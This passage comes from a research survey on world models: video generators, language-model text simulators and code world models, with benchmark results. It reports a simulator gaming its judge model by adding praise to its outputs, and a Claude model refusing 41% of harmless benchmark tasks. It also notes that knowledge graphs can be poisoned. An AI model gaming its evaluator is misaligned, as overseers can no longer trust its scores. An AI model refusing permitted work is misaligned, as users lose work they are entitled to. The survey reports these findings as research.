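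The best generator, VideoPoet, scored 29.5% for physical accuracy, and OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0%. Yet Sora's videos were the most convincing. A language model asked to tell them from real ones was right only 55.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Across the eight generators tested, realism and physical accuracy were not significantly related.

Scores have since risen. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) reports 62.6% in a Physics-IQ competition. Its method generates several continuations and uses V-JEPA 2, the model that predicts abstract states, to favour the less surprising ones. So the kind of model LeCun recommends can improve the video generators he criticises. The score is still far below 100%, although Physics-IQ is somewhat strict. For example, it penalises a generator for moving the camera even if the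 objects behave correctly.

### Does a generated world help an agent?

An agent may not need perfect physics, so researchers have started to measure whether generated video improves its decisions. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a loop. The agent proposes several courses of action, a generator shows what the agent would see after each, and the agent picks one, acts and repeats the process. In one task, the agent has to identify an object that is partly hidden or seen from an awkward angle, and it can move to get a better view.

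On this task, the agent succeeded about 50% of the time without a generator and about 61% with a small one fine-tuned on recordings of actions and the views that followed. Success with that generator rose from about 53% to 61% as the average number of simulations per attempt increased from 3 to 11. Fine-tuning on action recordings helped more than switching to a newer generator with better-looking output. An agent deciding whether to turn left needs an accurate view of what it would see afterward, and a better-looking image doesn't help if it shows the wrong side of the object.

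The gains were much smaller when a robot arm had to handle objects. Moving a camera around a still room mostly requires the right geometry, whereas gripping something depends on forces that the picture doesn't show.

*WorldArena* (2026) compares 14 world models for robots on video quality and on how well they work for producing training data, evaluating policies and planning actions. Models that generated good video often did not perform well on these three tasks. This agrees with the comparison of WorldSync and Ctrl-World, in which whether practice improved a robot's policy at all depended on the world model used.

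### Why a convincing scene can be wrong

A video generator learns to produce footage that resembles its training data, and many physical errors barely change how footage looks. Suppose a cup falls one metre from a shelf. With the correct gravity of 9.8 metres per second squared, it lands after 0.45 seconds. If the generator simulates gravity as 8, the cup lands after 0.50 seconds. A viewer would probably miss the difference, which is about one frame at 24 frames per second. But when the real cup reaches the floor, the simulated cup is still 18 centimetres above it. A robot that learned to catch cups in this simulation would close its hand in the wrong place.

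Other errors come from quantities that cameras don't record, such as friction. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car needs about 14 metres to brake to a stop if the friction coefficient is 0.7 and about 25 metres if it is 0.4, but the two roads can look the same. A generator could show a car stopping in 14 metres on a wet road with perfect reflections, and no single frame would look wrong.

Larger world models don't necessarily follow physics more accurately. NVIDIA's Cosmos is a family of world models that developers can adapt to their own robots and vehicles. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) compares videos generated by these models with physics-engine simulations of falling objects, dominoes and seesaws. The larger models produced better-looking video but did not follow the physics better.

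Genie also has to generate scenes that have nothing to do with real physics. Google DeepMind's examples include a river of stained glass and a laboratory robot whose liquid sets off electric sparks. This flexibility is useful for games and films but a drawback for safety tests, because a generator that will show whatever a user describes offers little evidence about what would really happen. TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* (2025) notes a more obvious fault, which is that people in Genie 3's worlds sometimes appeared to walk backwards.

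### Training and testing robots and cars

Errors in a simulator's physics can spoil a policy trained in it. They can also let an unsafe policy pass a test, which may make engineers more confident about releasing it. Some tests can tolerate a fair amount of error, though. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compared predictions from a version of Google's Veo video generator with more than 1,600 real-robot trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks. The simulator was better at ranking the policies than at predicting how often each would succeed. A ranking is enough to choose which version to develop further, but not to decide whether any version is safe. Suppose two policies spill water in 10% and 20% of real attempts, and the simulator predicts 2% and 4%. It ranks them correctly but understates each risk by a factor of five.

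Driving is the hardest case because developers most want to simulate rare events. Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to build a driving simulator, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*. Such a simulator can show a car meeting a tornado or an elephant, which no test fleet could arrange. But developers have very little real footage to check these scenes against, and Kang and colleagues found the largest errors in unfamiliar situations like these. Generated scenes can reveal that a car fails to notice an elephant, but they are much less reliable for showing whether the car would have stopped in time.

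One way around this is to let a physics engine calculate the motion and use a generator only for the appearance. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer does this by turning depth maps and outlines from an ordinary simulator into realistic video. In Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026), Google research director Tejas Kulkarni also predicts a combination of methods, with "hybrid world models" in which Gemini writes code and text and Genie turns them into a simulation in real time. Such a system's accuracy would depend partly on how well the language model works out what happens next.

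## How accurately language models simulate a described world

A language model can also do the whole simulation itself, in text. Its predictions are easier to check than generated video, because researchers can run the same action in the real program and compare its output with the prediction.

### GPT-4 and the cup in the sink

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024), Wang, Todd and colleagues ran what they describe as the first quantitative test of this ability. Their benchmark, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, contains 76,369 transitions from 31 text games about everyday tasks and elementary science. Each state is JSON text that lists every object and its properties, such as whether a sink is on. GPT-4 received the true current state, an action and, in most conditions, the rules of the game.

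Suppose an empty cup stands in a sink and the player turns on the tap. The action changes one property of the sink, and water then fills the cup, although the player did nothing to it. Wang, Todd and colleagues call the change to the sink *action-driven* and the filling of the cup *environment-driven*. When something changed, GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 77.1% of action-driven transitions and 49.7% of environment-driven ones. When it had to predict both together, it got at most 59.9% of transitions right. In these combined predictions, it tended to focus on the action and sometimes failed to update a property that it had updated correctly when asked only about the environment.

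GPT-4 simulated most on-off properties well. Its errors were concentrated in properties that required arithmetic, common sense or science, such as a temperature or the focus of a camera. It also relied heavily on the written rules. Without them, its best score on environment-driven changes was 24.4%, so it could not supply all the rules from its own knowledge.

These figures are one-step accuracies. Over ten steps, the p^k formula gives a 0.599^10, or about 0.6%, chance of a rollout with no mistakes. Including steps on which nothing changes helps only a little, although they are easier. In a format that lists only the changes, GPT-4 scored 59.5% on steps with a change and 72.2% on steps without one, so a ten-step rollout with five of each would have about a 1.5% chance of containing no mistakes.

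People scored 80% on a sample where GPT-4 scored about 50%, but this is not a fair estimate of the gap between them. Wang, Todd and colleagues took the five games on which GPT-4 was worst at simulating action-driven changes. From each game they tried to draw ten transitions that GPT-4 had got right and ten that it had got wrong, so its score was largely a product of the sampling. They did not select transitions that people found hard, and the four people tested had co-written the paper. Many of GPT-4's mistakes were still avoidable, because even if the people got right every transition that GPT-4 had, they needed to get about 60% of the others right to reach 80%.

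### Learning from records of an environment

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on five text environments: household chores (ALFWorld), simple experiments (SciWorld), adventure games with rooms and locked doors (TextWorld), a simulated online shop (WebShop), and imitated responses from software tools (StableToolBench). A prediction counted as correct only if it exactly matched the environment's real response, including the signal of whether the task had succeeded.

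The table gives the percentage of exact matches. The last column is for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that Li and colleagues *fine-tuned*, or trained further, on recorded interactions with each environment.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
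| TextWorld | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 |

Three examples raised GPT-5's score on SciWorld from 13.1% to 49.4%. So few examples can't teach a model much science, so much of the gain probably came from seeing the wording of the environment's responses. The scores without examples therefore understate how well these models can predict what happens.

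The fine-tuned model's near-perfect scores also need a qualification, because in ALFWorld and SciWorld the simulator received a full description of the starting state, including what was inside closed cupboards. It had to remember that a mug was in cabinet 3 and track where the agent took it, but it never had to guess where things were. Nobody can give a household robot's simulator such a description. In WebShop, by contrast, the simulator had no copy of the shop's catalogue and had to make up plausible search results.

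Fine-tuning also requires records of the environment, so it is most useful where a working version already exists. The records came from GPT-4o's attempts at the tasks, 40,000 for each of the first three environments and 70,000 for WebShop. Accuracy in the three structured environments levelled off after about 20,000 samples, but in StableToolBench it was still rising at 160,000 because software tools can respond in so many ways. The ALFWorld simulator did work well on new layouts and room types, so it had not just memorised particular houses.

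### How far errors spread in a rollout

To find out whether the simulators stayed useful over many steps, Li and colleagues ran each agent in three ways:

1. The agent attempts the tasks in the real environment.
2. It attempts them inside the world model.
3. The researchers replay the actions from step 2 in the real environment.

The *consistency ratio* is the success rate in step 3 divided by the success rate in step 1. A ratio of 1 means that actions chosen in the simulation succeed in reality as often as actions chosen in reality.

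The next table compares this ratio, averaged over seven agents, with the p^k estimate for ten steps. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average length of roughly ten steps for its own tests in WebShop and TextWorld. Rollouts in the other two environments may be longer.

| Environment | One-step accuracy | Chance of ten exact predictions | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
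| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 99% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 87% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 3% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 10% | 0.67 |

The formula is far too pessimistic for TextWorld and WebShop because many of the errors it counts are harmless. TextWorld can describe the same room in several ways, and exact matching counts all but one of them as wrong. In WebShop, a wrong price matters little if the agent never considers that product. The figure of under 1%, extrapolated from GPT-4's 59.9%, is therefore a fair estimate of how often a ten-step rollout would be perfect, but a poor guide to how often it would be useful.

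WebShop's low ratio comes mostly from the simulated search results. When Li and colleagues started the rollout with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The simulator could predict what followed a click reasonably well, but it couldn't predict what the shop had in stock.

The simulators also worked less well for weak agents. GPT-4o-mini's ratio in WebShop was only 0.16, because it often took actions unlike those in the recordings. In SciWorld, adding recordings from several other agents raised its ratio from 0.49 to 0.81. MuZero's model has a similar weakness, which limits how useful both it and the simulators are in safety tests.

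### Why matching text can mislead

A simulation can have a consistency ratio close to 1 and still differ greatly from the real environment. Huang and colleagues ran a small agent, Qwen3-8B, on 200 WebShop tasks. It completed 29 in the real shop. When the actions it took in the simulation were replayed in the real shop, they completed 24, which gives a ratio of 0.83. But only 10 of those 24 tasks were among the original 29, and the agent had failed the other 14 in the real shop. Huang and colleagues therefore prefer the *pairwise consistency ratio*, the share of the tasks completed in the real shop that the replayed actions also complete, which is 0.34 here.

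A simulator can also make tasks too easy, so an agent tested only there may look better than it is. In TextWorld, a very small agent solved none of 200 real games but appeared to solve 85 (42.5%) inside Li and colleagues' world model. The simulator may leave out an obstacle, such as a locked door, or write text that resembles the end of a successful game.

Measures of how closely a simulated page matches the real one don't necessarily show whether it is useful to an agent. Huang and colleagues altered real WebShop pages by removing either products the agent did not need or the one product it was about to select. A useful measure should score the page without the target much lower. But the usual measure of shared words gave that page 0.96 and the page without the irrelevant products 0.80, because deleting one product removes less text than deleting several. GPT-4o, used as a judge of content,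 also rated the page without the target higher, while exact matching gave both pages zero.

Their alternative, *behaviour consistency*, asks whether the predicted state would lead an agent to act as it would in the real one. They take the next action from a recording and calculate how likely a fixed reference agent would be to choose it in each state:

reward = −| ℓ(next action, given the predicted state) − ℓ(next action, given the real state) |

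Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the recorded action. The reward is zero if the action is equally likely in both states. It falls if the prediction leaves out a reason for the action or makes the action look more attractive than it should. On a version of this measure scaled from 0 to 1, removing the irrelevant products scored 0.76 and removing the target scored 0.10.

Training Li and colleagues' world model with this reward cut the small agent's false successes in TextWorld from 85 to 19. In WebShop, Qwen3-8B's pairwise ratio rose from 0.345 to 0.483, but GPT-5's rose only from 0.73 to 0.74. Huang and colleagues trained each version once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

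Such a world model also helps an agent plan. When GPT-4o compared the predicted results of five possible actions at each step, its WebShop success rate rose from 19.0% to 26.5%. The original world model already gave 26.0%, so nearly all of this gain came from looking ahead rather than from changes to the model.

Behaviour consistency is a good standard for predicting whether an agent will finish a task, but a weaker one for testing safety. If the reference agent ignores a warning on the page, a simulator can drop the warning without losing any reward. A simulator for safety tests needs to preserve details that matter to the people affected, even if no agent acts on them.

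### Vetoing a purchase

Li and colleagues also used the world model to check the one irreversible step in WebShop, the checkout, which ends the task whether or not the agent has chosen the right product. The agent first simulated the checkout, then bought the product if the world model predicted success and kept shopping otherwise. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with different limits on the number of checks.

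| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 32.4 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 29.4 | 25.6 |
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 51.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |

Checking helped every agent, and two checks nearly doubled GPT-4-turbo's success rate, but the strongest agents gained much less. With at most 200 test tasks, a difference of one or two percentage points could easily be chance.

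More checks often made the results worse. Li and colleagues attribute this to the text that each check adds to the agent's history, which shifts the agent's behaviour away from the recordings used to train the world model. Repeated attempts also give the simulator more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly approves 10% of bad purchases and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes ten bad purchases will get at least one approved about 65% of the time.

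The success rate is also an imperfect measure of how well a safety check works. If the model blocks a wrong purchase and the agent then runs out of steps, the task still counts as a failure. A safety engineer would want to know how many bad purchases the model approved and how many good ones it blocked.

### Terminals, websites and software projects

Developers of AI agents now want to simulate the software their agents work in. Training an agent in real software can require thousands of separate machines, and some actions can't be undone. The Qwen team at Alibaba therefore trained a simulator on more than 10 million recorded interactions (*Qwen-AgentWorld*, 2026). The simulator covers seven environments, including command-line terminals, software projects, web search, websites and Android phones.

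No simulator could match every character of a terminal's output, so the team's test, AgentWorldBench, applies different standards to different content. If a command prints a file that the agent wrote earlier, the prediction must match exactly. Timestamps and the version numbers of preinstalled programs only have to be plausible. A judge model compares each prediction with the real output and scores it for format, facts, consistency, realism and completeness. The final score runs from 0 to 100 but is not the percentage of correct predictions.

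The largest Qwen-AgentWorld model had the highest average, 58.7, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 56.6. A lead of 0.4 points on the developer's own benchmark is weak evidence that the model is better. Scores varied much more between environments. The best score was 70.1 for calls to external tools and 68.5 for software projects, but only 37.8 for web search. As in WebShop, a model can learn how a search page works without knowing what a search will find today.

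A simulator can also learn to exploit a judge model. During training, Qwen-AgentWorld learned to raise its scores without becoming more accurate by adding praise to its predictions, such as a statement that an operation had succeeded with every field filled in correctly. The team reduced the problem by separating the prediction from the rest of the model's output, judging predictable content by exact match, and basing a tenth of the reward on fixed checks.

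Web simulators raise similar questions about measurement. *DynaWeb* (2026) predicts a description of what an action changes, then applies it to a text outline of the page. One of the two scores in *WebWorld* (2026) depends on whether a judge finds the predicted page more realistic than the real one, so a convincing page that ignores the user's click could score well. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which a judge sees two real pages, one produced by the chosen action and one by a different action, and must match the prediction to the right one. This is closer to what a planner needs, since a prediction that fits both pages can't help it choose between the actions.

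Visual similarity may not be enough to judge a simulator of graphical interfaces. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) also tests simulators on cases that depend on hidden state, and scores these separately. For example, two identical "Pay" screens could lead to different results if one account has an expired card.

Training an agent to complete tasks doesn't automatically make it good at such predictions. *ECHO* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning barely improved terminal agents' ability to predict a terminal's output, whereas training them directly on the output improved it a great deal. This suggests that present training methods may teach agents useful habits long before they teach an accurate model of the environment. The finding doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues' theorem, which concerns agents that are competent at a very wide range of goals.

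An inaccurate simulator can still be useful for training agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* trained a small agent in 4,000 simulated office environments, which raised its score on one benchmark from 65.4 to 69.7 and on another from 47.9 to 55.0. Using a general Qwen model as the simulator gave almost no improvement, so the quality of the simulation mattered. For web search, an agent trained on deliberately difficult simulated results scored 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for one trained with a live search engine. The team could even invent all the facts in the simulated world, because the agent was learning how to search rather than what is true. But when an agent uses a simulator to decide whether to delete a file or make a payment, the simulator has to predict correctly what the real system will do.

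### Frontier models and long histories

*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, October 2026) is a harder test of 20 recent models. It was published by researchers at Patronus AI, a company that develops its own text world model. The 1,632 tasks come from code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. In each task, the model received the history of an interaction and a final action, and had to predict the response. The correct answers came from running the action in a program.

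GPT-6 Astra passed 49.6% of the tasks, followed by Grok 4.6 with 28.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 26.4%. Every model failed the same 631 tasks. Claude's score is misleadingly low because Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards blocked many harmless tasks, and refusals counted as failures. Claude refused 41% of the tasks and passed about 45% of the rest, though the refused tasks may have been harder or easier than average. Specialised simulators did worse. The smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model passed 14.5%, and Patronus's own model passed only 5.2%, so the company did not design the test to favour its own product.

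These GlobeBench scores don't show that GPT-6 Astra is a worse simulator than GPT-4 was in 2024. GPT-4 received the complete current state of a small game in its test, while GlobeBench often requires a model to reconstruct the state from hundreds of earlier actions.

The models' average success rate was 43.5% when an action changed nothing, about 27% when it changed only things named in the action, and 5.1% when it also changed other things, as when turning on the tap fills the cup. This looks like the weakness that Wang, Todd and colleagues found, but nearly all the tasks in the last group are long audits in which one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. The low score could also come from the length of the history or the strict marking. GPT-6 Astra passed 34.3% of these tasks, compared with 8.4% for the next best model, so the difficulty is not a fixed limit of language models.

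GlobeBench tests one prediction at a time, so it doesn't measure how errors compound over successive predictions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, reports that computer-use agents in experiments identified a single next state fairly reliably but were much worse at planning whole procedures.

In a long simulation, a language model can lose track of a value that is never displayed. In one audit task, the history sets or changes a hidden number 49 times over 720 turns. For the final action, the model must determine which requests the system should allow, under rules that depend on that number. GPT-6 Astra calculated the correct value, 89, and allowed the first request. Grok 4.6 calculated 262, applied the rules correctly to that number, and denied the request. Saban and colleagues read 22 tasks closely and found that most differences between models came from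 errors in the hidden state rather than in applying the rules. A conventional program would avoid Grok 4.6's mistake by storing the number in a variable.

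## World models written as code or rules, compared with language models

An alternative to simulating the world in text is to write the world model as explicit rules. Storing a number in a variable is a small example. People have written such rules by hand for decades, and language models can now do much of the writing.

### Ways to write a world model down

A *hand-coded simulator* is a program with a transition function written by a person. OpenSpiel, a library of board and card games for AI research, contains many. The text games that Wang, Todd and colleagues used to test GPT-4 are also hand-coded.

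A *planning-language domain* lists the possible actions, with the conditions each one requires and the changes it makes. The most common language for this is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. In simplified form, an entry for lifting a cup might read:

lift the cup

preconditions: the hand is empty; the cup is on the table

effects: the hand holds the cup; the cup is not on the table

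A planner searches for a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is taken. Anything an action's effects don't mention stays the same in the model, which keeps the entries short. But if the entry for tilting a cup doesn't mention water, the planner will predict that a cup of water stays full when turned upside down.

A *knowledge graph* stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (mug, is in, cabinet 3). It has no rules for what an action changes, so it isn't a world model by the definition used here, but it can supply the facts a world model starts from.

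A *code world model* is a world model written as an executable program, often by a language model. Once the program is written, an ordinary computer can run it as often as a planner needs. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, such programs range from web pages and planning-language actions to full simulators, and people can inspect, replay and check them separately from the language model. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), another survey, describes Web World Models, which keep the state of the world in ordinary web code and use a language model for descriptions and high-level decisions.

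Explicit rules give exact results when they are correct, but they don't cover cases nobody wrote a rule for. A simulated sink will fill a cup correctly every time, but no cup will ever leak if nobody wrote a rule for cracked cups. A language model will attempt almost any case, including a cracked cup standing on a laptop. Its mistakes, such as GPT-4's inconsistent updates, are harder to foresee than those of a program, which gives the same answer to the same case every time.

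Many benchmarks can't show whether coded world models or language models are more accurate, because a hand-coded simulator supplied the correct answers. The program behind GPT-4's test, for example, would automatically score 100%. Comparing the two this way also ignores the work of writing the program. A fair comparison needs an environment for which researchers have to build both kinds of model, preferably from the same description and recordings.

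### From a rulebook to a program

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, asked a language model to write the program. Their system learns a new game in these steps:

1. It plays five complete games with random moves and records what happens.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, receives the recordings and the rules in plain language. It writes Python functions that list the legal moves, compute the next state, show what each player can see, and determine the rewards and the end of the game.
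3. The system turns every recorded transition into *unit tests*, which are small automatic checks. For example, a test checks whether the program produces the recorded next state from the recorded state and move.
4. When a test fails, Gemini receives the error message and revises the program. The system keeps several versions and mostly revises those that pass many tests or have had few revisions. It stops when one passes everything or after 500 attempts.
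5. During play, a tree search runs 1,000 simulations inside the program before each move.

In card games, a player can't see the opponent's hand, so Gemini also writes a function that proposes a history of deals and moves consistent with what the player has seen. The system checks this function by running the proposed history through the game program and comparing the result with the player's real observations.

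Lehrach and colleagues tried ten games, including four they invented so that Gemini could not have seen them in training. After the repairs, they checked the programs on 10,000 new transitions from each game. An asterisk marks the invented games.

| Game | Hidden information | Accuracy on new transitions | Calls to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | No | 100% | 2.0 |
| Connect Four | No | 100% | 2.0 |
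| Generalized tic-tac-toe* | No | 100% | 2.4 |
| Generalized chess* | No | 100% | 5.2 |
| Backgammon | No | 99.9% | 16.8 |
| Quadranto* | Yes | 100% | 6.0 |
| Leduc poker | Yes | 99.8% | 4.4 |
| Bargaining | Yes | 98.3% | 23.0 |
| Hand of war* | Yes | 98.1% | 144.0 |
| Gin rummy | Yes | 74.6% | 500.0 |

The method failed only on gin rummy, where the paper's text gives its accuracy as 79%. Lehrach and colleagues attribute the failure to the game's scoring, which has several stages that Gemini could not reproduce from a few examples.

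For the hidden-information games in the table, the recordings revealed the hidden cards after the fact. When the researchers withheld this information, the system could no longer check its transitions directly, and the code for guessing hidden histories became less reliable. In Bargaining, that code's accuracy on new games fell from 100% to 67%.

The system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of the ten games, all except hand of war. This compares only playing strength, because Gemini chose moves directly and was not asked to predict the next state. Many of the wins were forfeits, because players did not receive a list of legal moves and lost the game if they tried an illegal one. All 200 wins in backgammon and 189 of the 200 in generalized chess were forfeits by Gemini. In gin rummy, Gemini forfeited at least 99% of its games, but the code-based player also forfeited 94% of its games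 against an opponent that used the true rules.

Other games are better evidence of skill because few of them ended in forfeit. The code-based player won all 200 games of Connect Four, three of them by forfeit, and 182 of 200 games of generalized tic-tac-toe, with no forfeits. A correct program lets a search look many moves ahead, which a language model choosing moves directly may not do well. Gemini 2.5 Pro was released in 2025, and newer models may make fewer illegal moves.

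To test the generated programs, Lehrach and colleagues also matched the code-based player against one that used the same kind of search with the true rules. They conclude that the two played about equally well. That fits four of the five games without hidden information, but in backgammon the player with the generated program lost 92 of 100 games when it moved first and 93 when it moved second. It lost this often even though the generated backgammon programs averaged 99.93% accuracy on new transitions. The cause could be a rare but important error, or something in how the search handled the dice.

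### Predicting the next state

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using three small simulated worlds with written rules. In one method, a language model with 7 billion parameters turned the rules into code. In the other, a language model predicted each next state directly. The code got all 24 of its 20-step rollouts exactly right, while direct prediction got none right. In one of the worlds, direct prediction made its first error at step 2.3 on average, roughly what a one-step accuracy of 57% would produce.

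This is strong evidence that code avoids compounding error once someone has stated the rules. It doesn't show that a language model can discover rules, and the paper makes no such claim. With only 24 rollouts, the code's true success rate could be as low as 86%.

Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *CASSANDRA*, ran a harder contest in a business simulator called Mini Amusement Parks. An agent builds rides, runs shops and hires staff, and some results depend on chance. The researchers compared three systems, all built with GPT-4.1-mini:

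- CASSANDRA, their own system, uses code for whatever follows fixed rules, such as paying for a ride. It uses a network of probability distributions for whatever depends on chance, such as the number of guests.
- WorldCoder is an earlier system in which a language model writes one program and revises it until it explains the observations. The original explores the environment for itself, so Lymperopoulos and colleagues adapted it to learn from recordings.
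- WALL-E asks a language model to predict the next state. It also learns rules in code that check whether an action is possible.

The table combines both studies. The errors are on a scale where each variable's range is 1, so lower is better.

| Environment | Measure | Code-based model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three small worlds | 20-step rollouts without a mistake | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
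| One small world, far outside ordinary conditions | Correct single steps, out of ten | 100% | 40% |
| Amusement park | Correct on whether an action is possible | CASSANDRA 94.5%, WorldCoder 90.5% | WALL-E 87.8% |
| Amusement park | Correct categories | CASSANDRA 100%, WorldCoder 100% | WALL-E 94.4% |
| Amusement park | Error in numbers that follow fixed rules | CASSANDRA 0.176, WorldCoder 0.483 | WALL-E 0.084 |
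| Amusement park | Error in numbers that depend on chance | CASSANDRA 0.248 | WALL-E 0.515 |
| Amusement park | Seconds per prediction | CASSANDRA 10.7, WorldCoder 3.4 | WALL-E 222.3 |

Code did better on most measures, but the language model made the smallest errors on numbers that follow fixed rules, where one would expect code to be more accurate. This is probably partly because the simulator's documentation leaves out the formula that gives less and less credit for duplicate rides. GPT-4.1-mini couldn't work out the formula when writing WorldCoder's program, which stopped improving once it explained 86.7% of the training transitions. A program with the wrong formula makes the same kind of error every time. WALL-E's language model received five similar recorded transitions with each question, so it could estimate a plausible number without knowing the formula.

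Checking whether an action is possible is a separate skill from predicting its effects. Lymperopoulos and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues as evidence that language models are unreliable at verifying both. WALL-E's score of 87.8% already includes some help from code. CASSANDRA did better, raising its accuracy from 85.9% to 94.5% by repairing one small function at a time and keeping a repair only if it also improved predictions on other recorded transitions.

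The chance-driven numbers in CASSANDRA come from small neural networks trained on the recordings, so that row doesn't compare a language model with code. GPT-4.1-mini was small even when it was new, and a stronger language model would probably do better in both roles.

With more data, a language model can become almost as exact as code in a structured environment, but the near-perfect ALFWorld simulator in *From Word to World* needed 40,000 recorded attempts. Lehrach and colleagues reached similar accuracy in most of their games with the written rules and five recordings. *Agentic World Modeling* likewise describes WorldCoder as needing little experience and adapting to new environments by editing its code.

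The systems differed more in planning than in accuracy. When a planner used each model to run the amusement park, CASSANDRA's park avoided bankruptcy for 50 days in 95% of runs, compared with 27% for WALL-E. Speed explains part of this gap. The planners had about an hour per action, in which they could make about 340 predictions one after another with CASSANDRA but only about 16 with WALL-E.

However, speed doesn't explain why simplified versions of CASSANDRA did so badly. A model can have a low average error and still get an important relationship wrong. One simplified version predicted the chance-driven variables independently of one another. Its error was almost the same as the full system's (0.254 compared with 0.248), but its park survived in only 29% of runs. In a smaller coffee-shop simulator, all versions had statistically equal errors, but the planner ended with a budget of 9,951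 when it used the full system and 4,853 when the model treated the variables as independent. That model left out how customer satisfaction brings in more customers, so the planner didn't account for the benefit of keeping them satisfied.

Explicit structure makes some of these mistakes visible. The coffee-shop model contained a false link between the stocks of coffee and milk, and the researchers could see it in the diagram. With WALL-E, they would have had to infer such a mistake from many separate predictions.

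### Adding facts from a knowledge graph

Some errors in a simulation come from missing facts rather than missing rules. In WebShop, for example, the missing facts are what the simulated shop has in stock. A language model can look up these facts in a knowledge graph instead of relying on its memory.

Whether this helps depends on what the language model already knows. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (2026) tested several models with and without a medical graph:

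| Questions | Language model alone | With the knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, a set of medical exam questions | Varies by model | Within 3.4 points of the model alone |
| Invented facts, absent from all training data | About 22% | About 100% |

On MedQA, the differences were small enough to be due to chance, although the models made correct queries 82% of the time. The models had presumably learned most of the relevant facts in training, so the remaining errors probably came from reasoning. On the invented facts, a model without the graph could only guess among four options. Models with the graph scored nearly 100%, which shows that they can look things up reliably when the graph contains the answer.

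The graph's structure may matter less than its contents. The same study also tested agents on new facts placed in ordinary documents. An agent that extracted the facts into a graph was about as accurate as one that retrieved the text directly. The graph's advantages were that the language model had to process each fact only once and every stored fact had a record of its source.

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested which facts in a graph help language models answer questions. Finding where a film's director was born, for example, requires a chain of two triples, one linking the film to its director and one linking the director to a birthplace. Across six language models and two benchmarks, Canedo replaced every triple outside the chain needed for the answer with unrelated facts. The F1 score, which combines completeness and precision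 on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by only 0.003. Removing the chain eliminated most of the benefit of having a graph.

The wording of the prompt can also affect comparisons like these. Researchers often add an instruction on how to use the supplied facts. Canedo found that giving this instruction only to the models with a graph can make the graph falsely appear to harm answers that need long chains of reasoning.

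A knowledge base helps most clearly with obscure subjects. *KARLA* (2026) used YAGO, a large public knowledge base, on questions about little-known people and things. Without it, the language models did poorly regardless of size. KARLA inserts the answer from the knowledge base directly into the model's text. It was more accurate than a system that shows the model the nearby facts and leaves it to select an answer, a setup in which the model can still answer from a false memory.

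Because the models rely so closely on the graph, their answers can be no more accurate than the facts stored in it. Canedo reports that the models don't detect when they are given the wrong part of a graph. Anyone who can write to the graph can therefore plant false answers without putting a suspicious instruction in the prompt that might reveal the attack.

### Programs that pass every test and still lose

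Code world models have a similar weakness, because a planner relies on a program with a missing rule as much as on a correct one. Unit tests can catch the missing rule only if the recorded games include an event to which it applies.

In the single-author preprint *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) measured how much harm such an omission can do. He started with the generalized chess game that Lehrach and colleagues invented, in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general on a five-by-five board. He then added a rule that the player with more pieces wins if both generals are still alive after 100 turns. The rule decides only 2.5% of games between random players, but a much larger share between competent ones, who often manoeuvre until the limit. Aguilar Martín says that it decides about half of games between competent players, though his other measurements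 suggest that only 28% to 43% of those games reach the limit.

A program without this rule can pass every test that uses random games, and it is right about at least 98% of the positions its planner visits. To measure the effect of this omission alone, Aguilar Martín used a hand-written program that was correct except for the missing rule. A player using this program scored 40.4% against a player with the true rules, counting a draw as half a win. When both players had the true rules, the corresponding score was 49.5%, so the missing rule lowered the score by 9.1 percentage points.

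Programs that GPT-5.4-mini wrote from the incomplete rules did worse. Nine of 20 passed the tests, and those nine won 34.5% of their games. They probably contained other small mistakes.

Aguilar Martín's formula for the expected harm is

harm = play cost × (1 − rarity)^N

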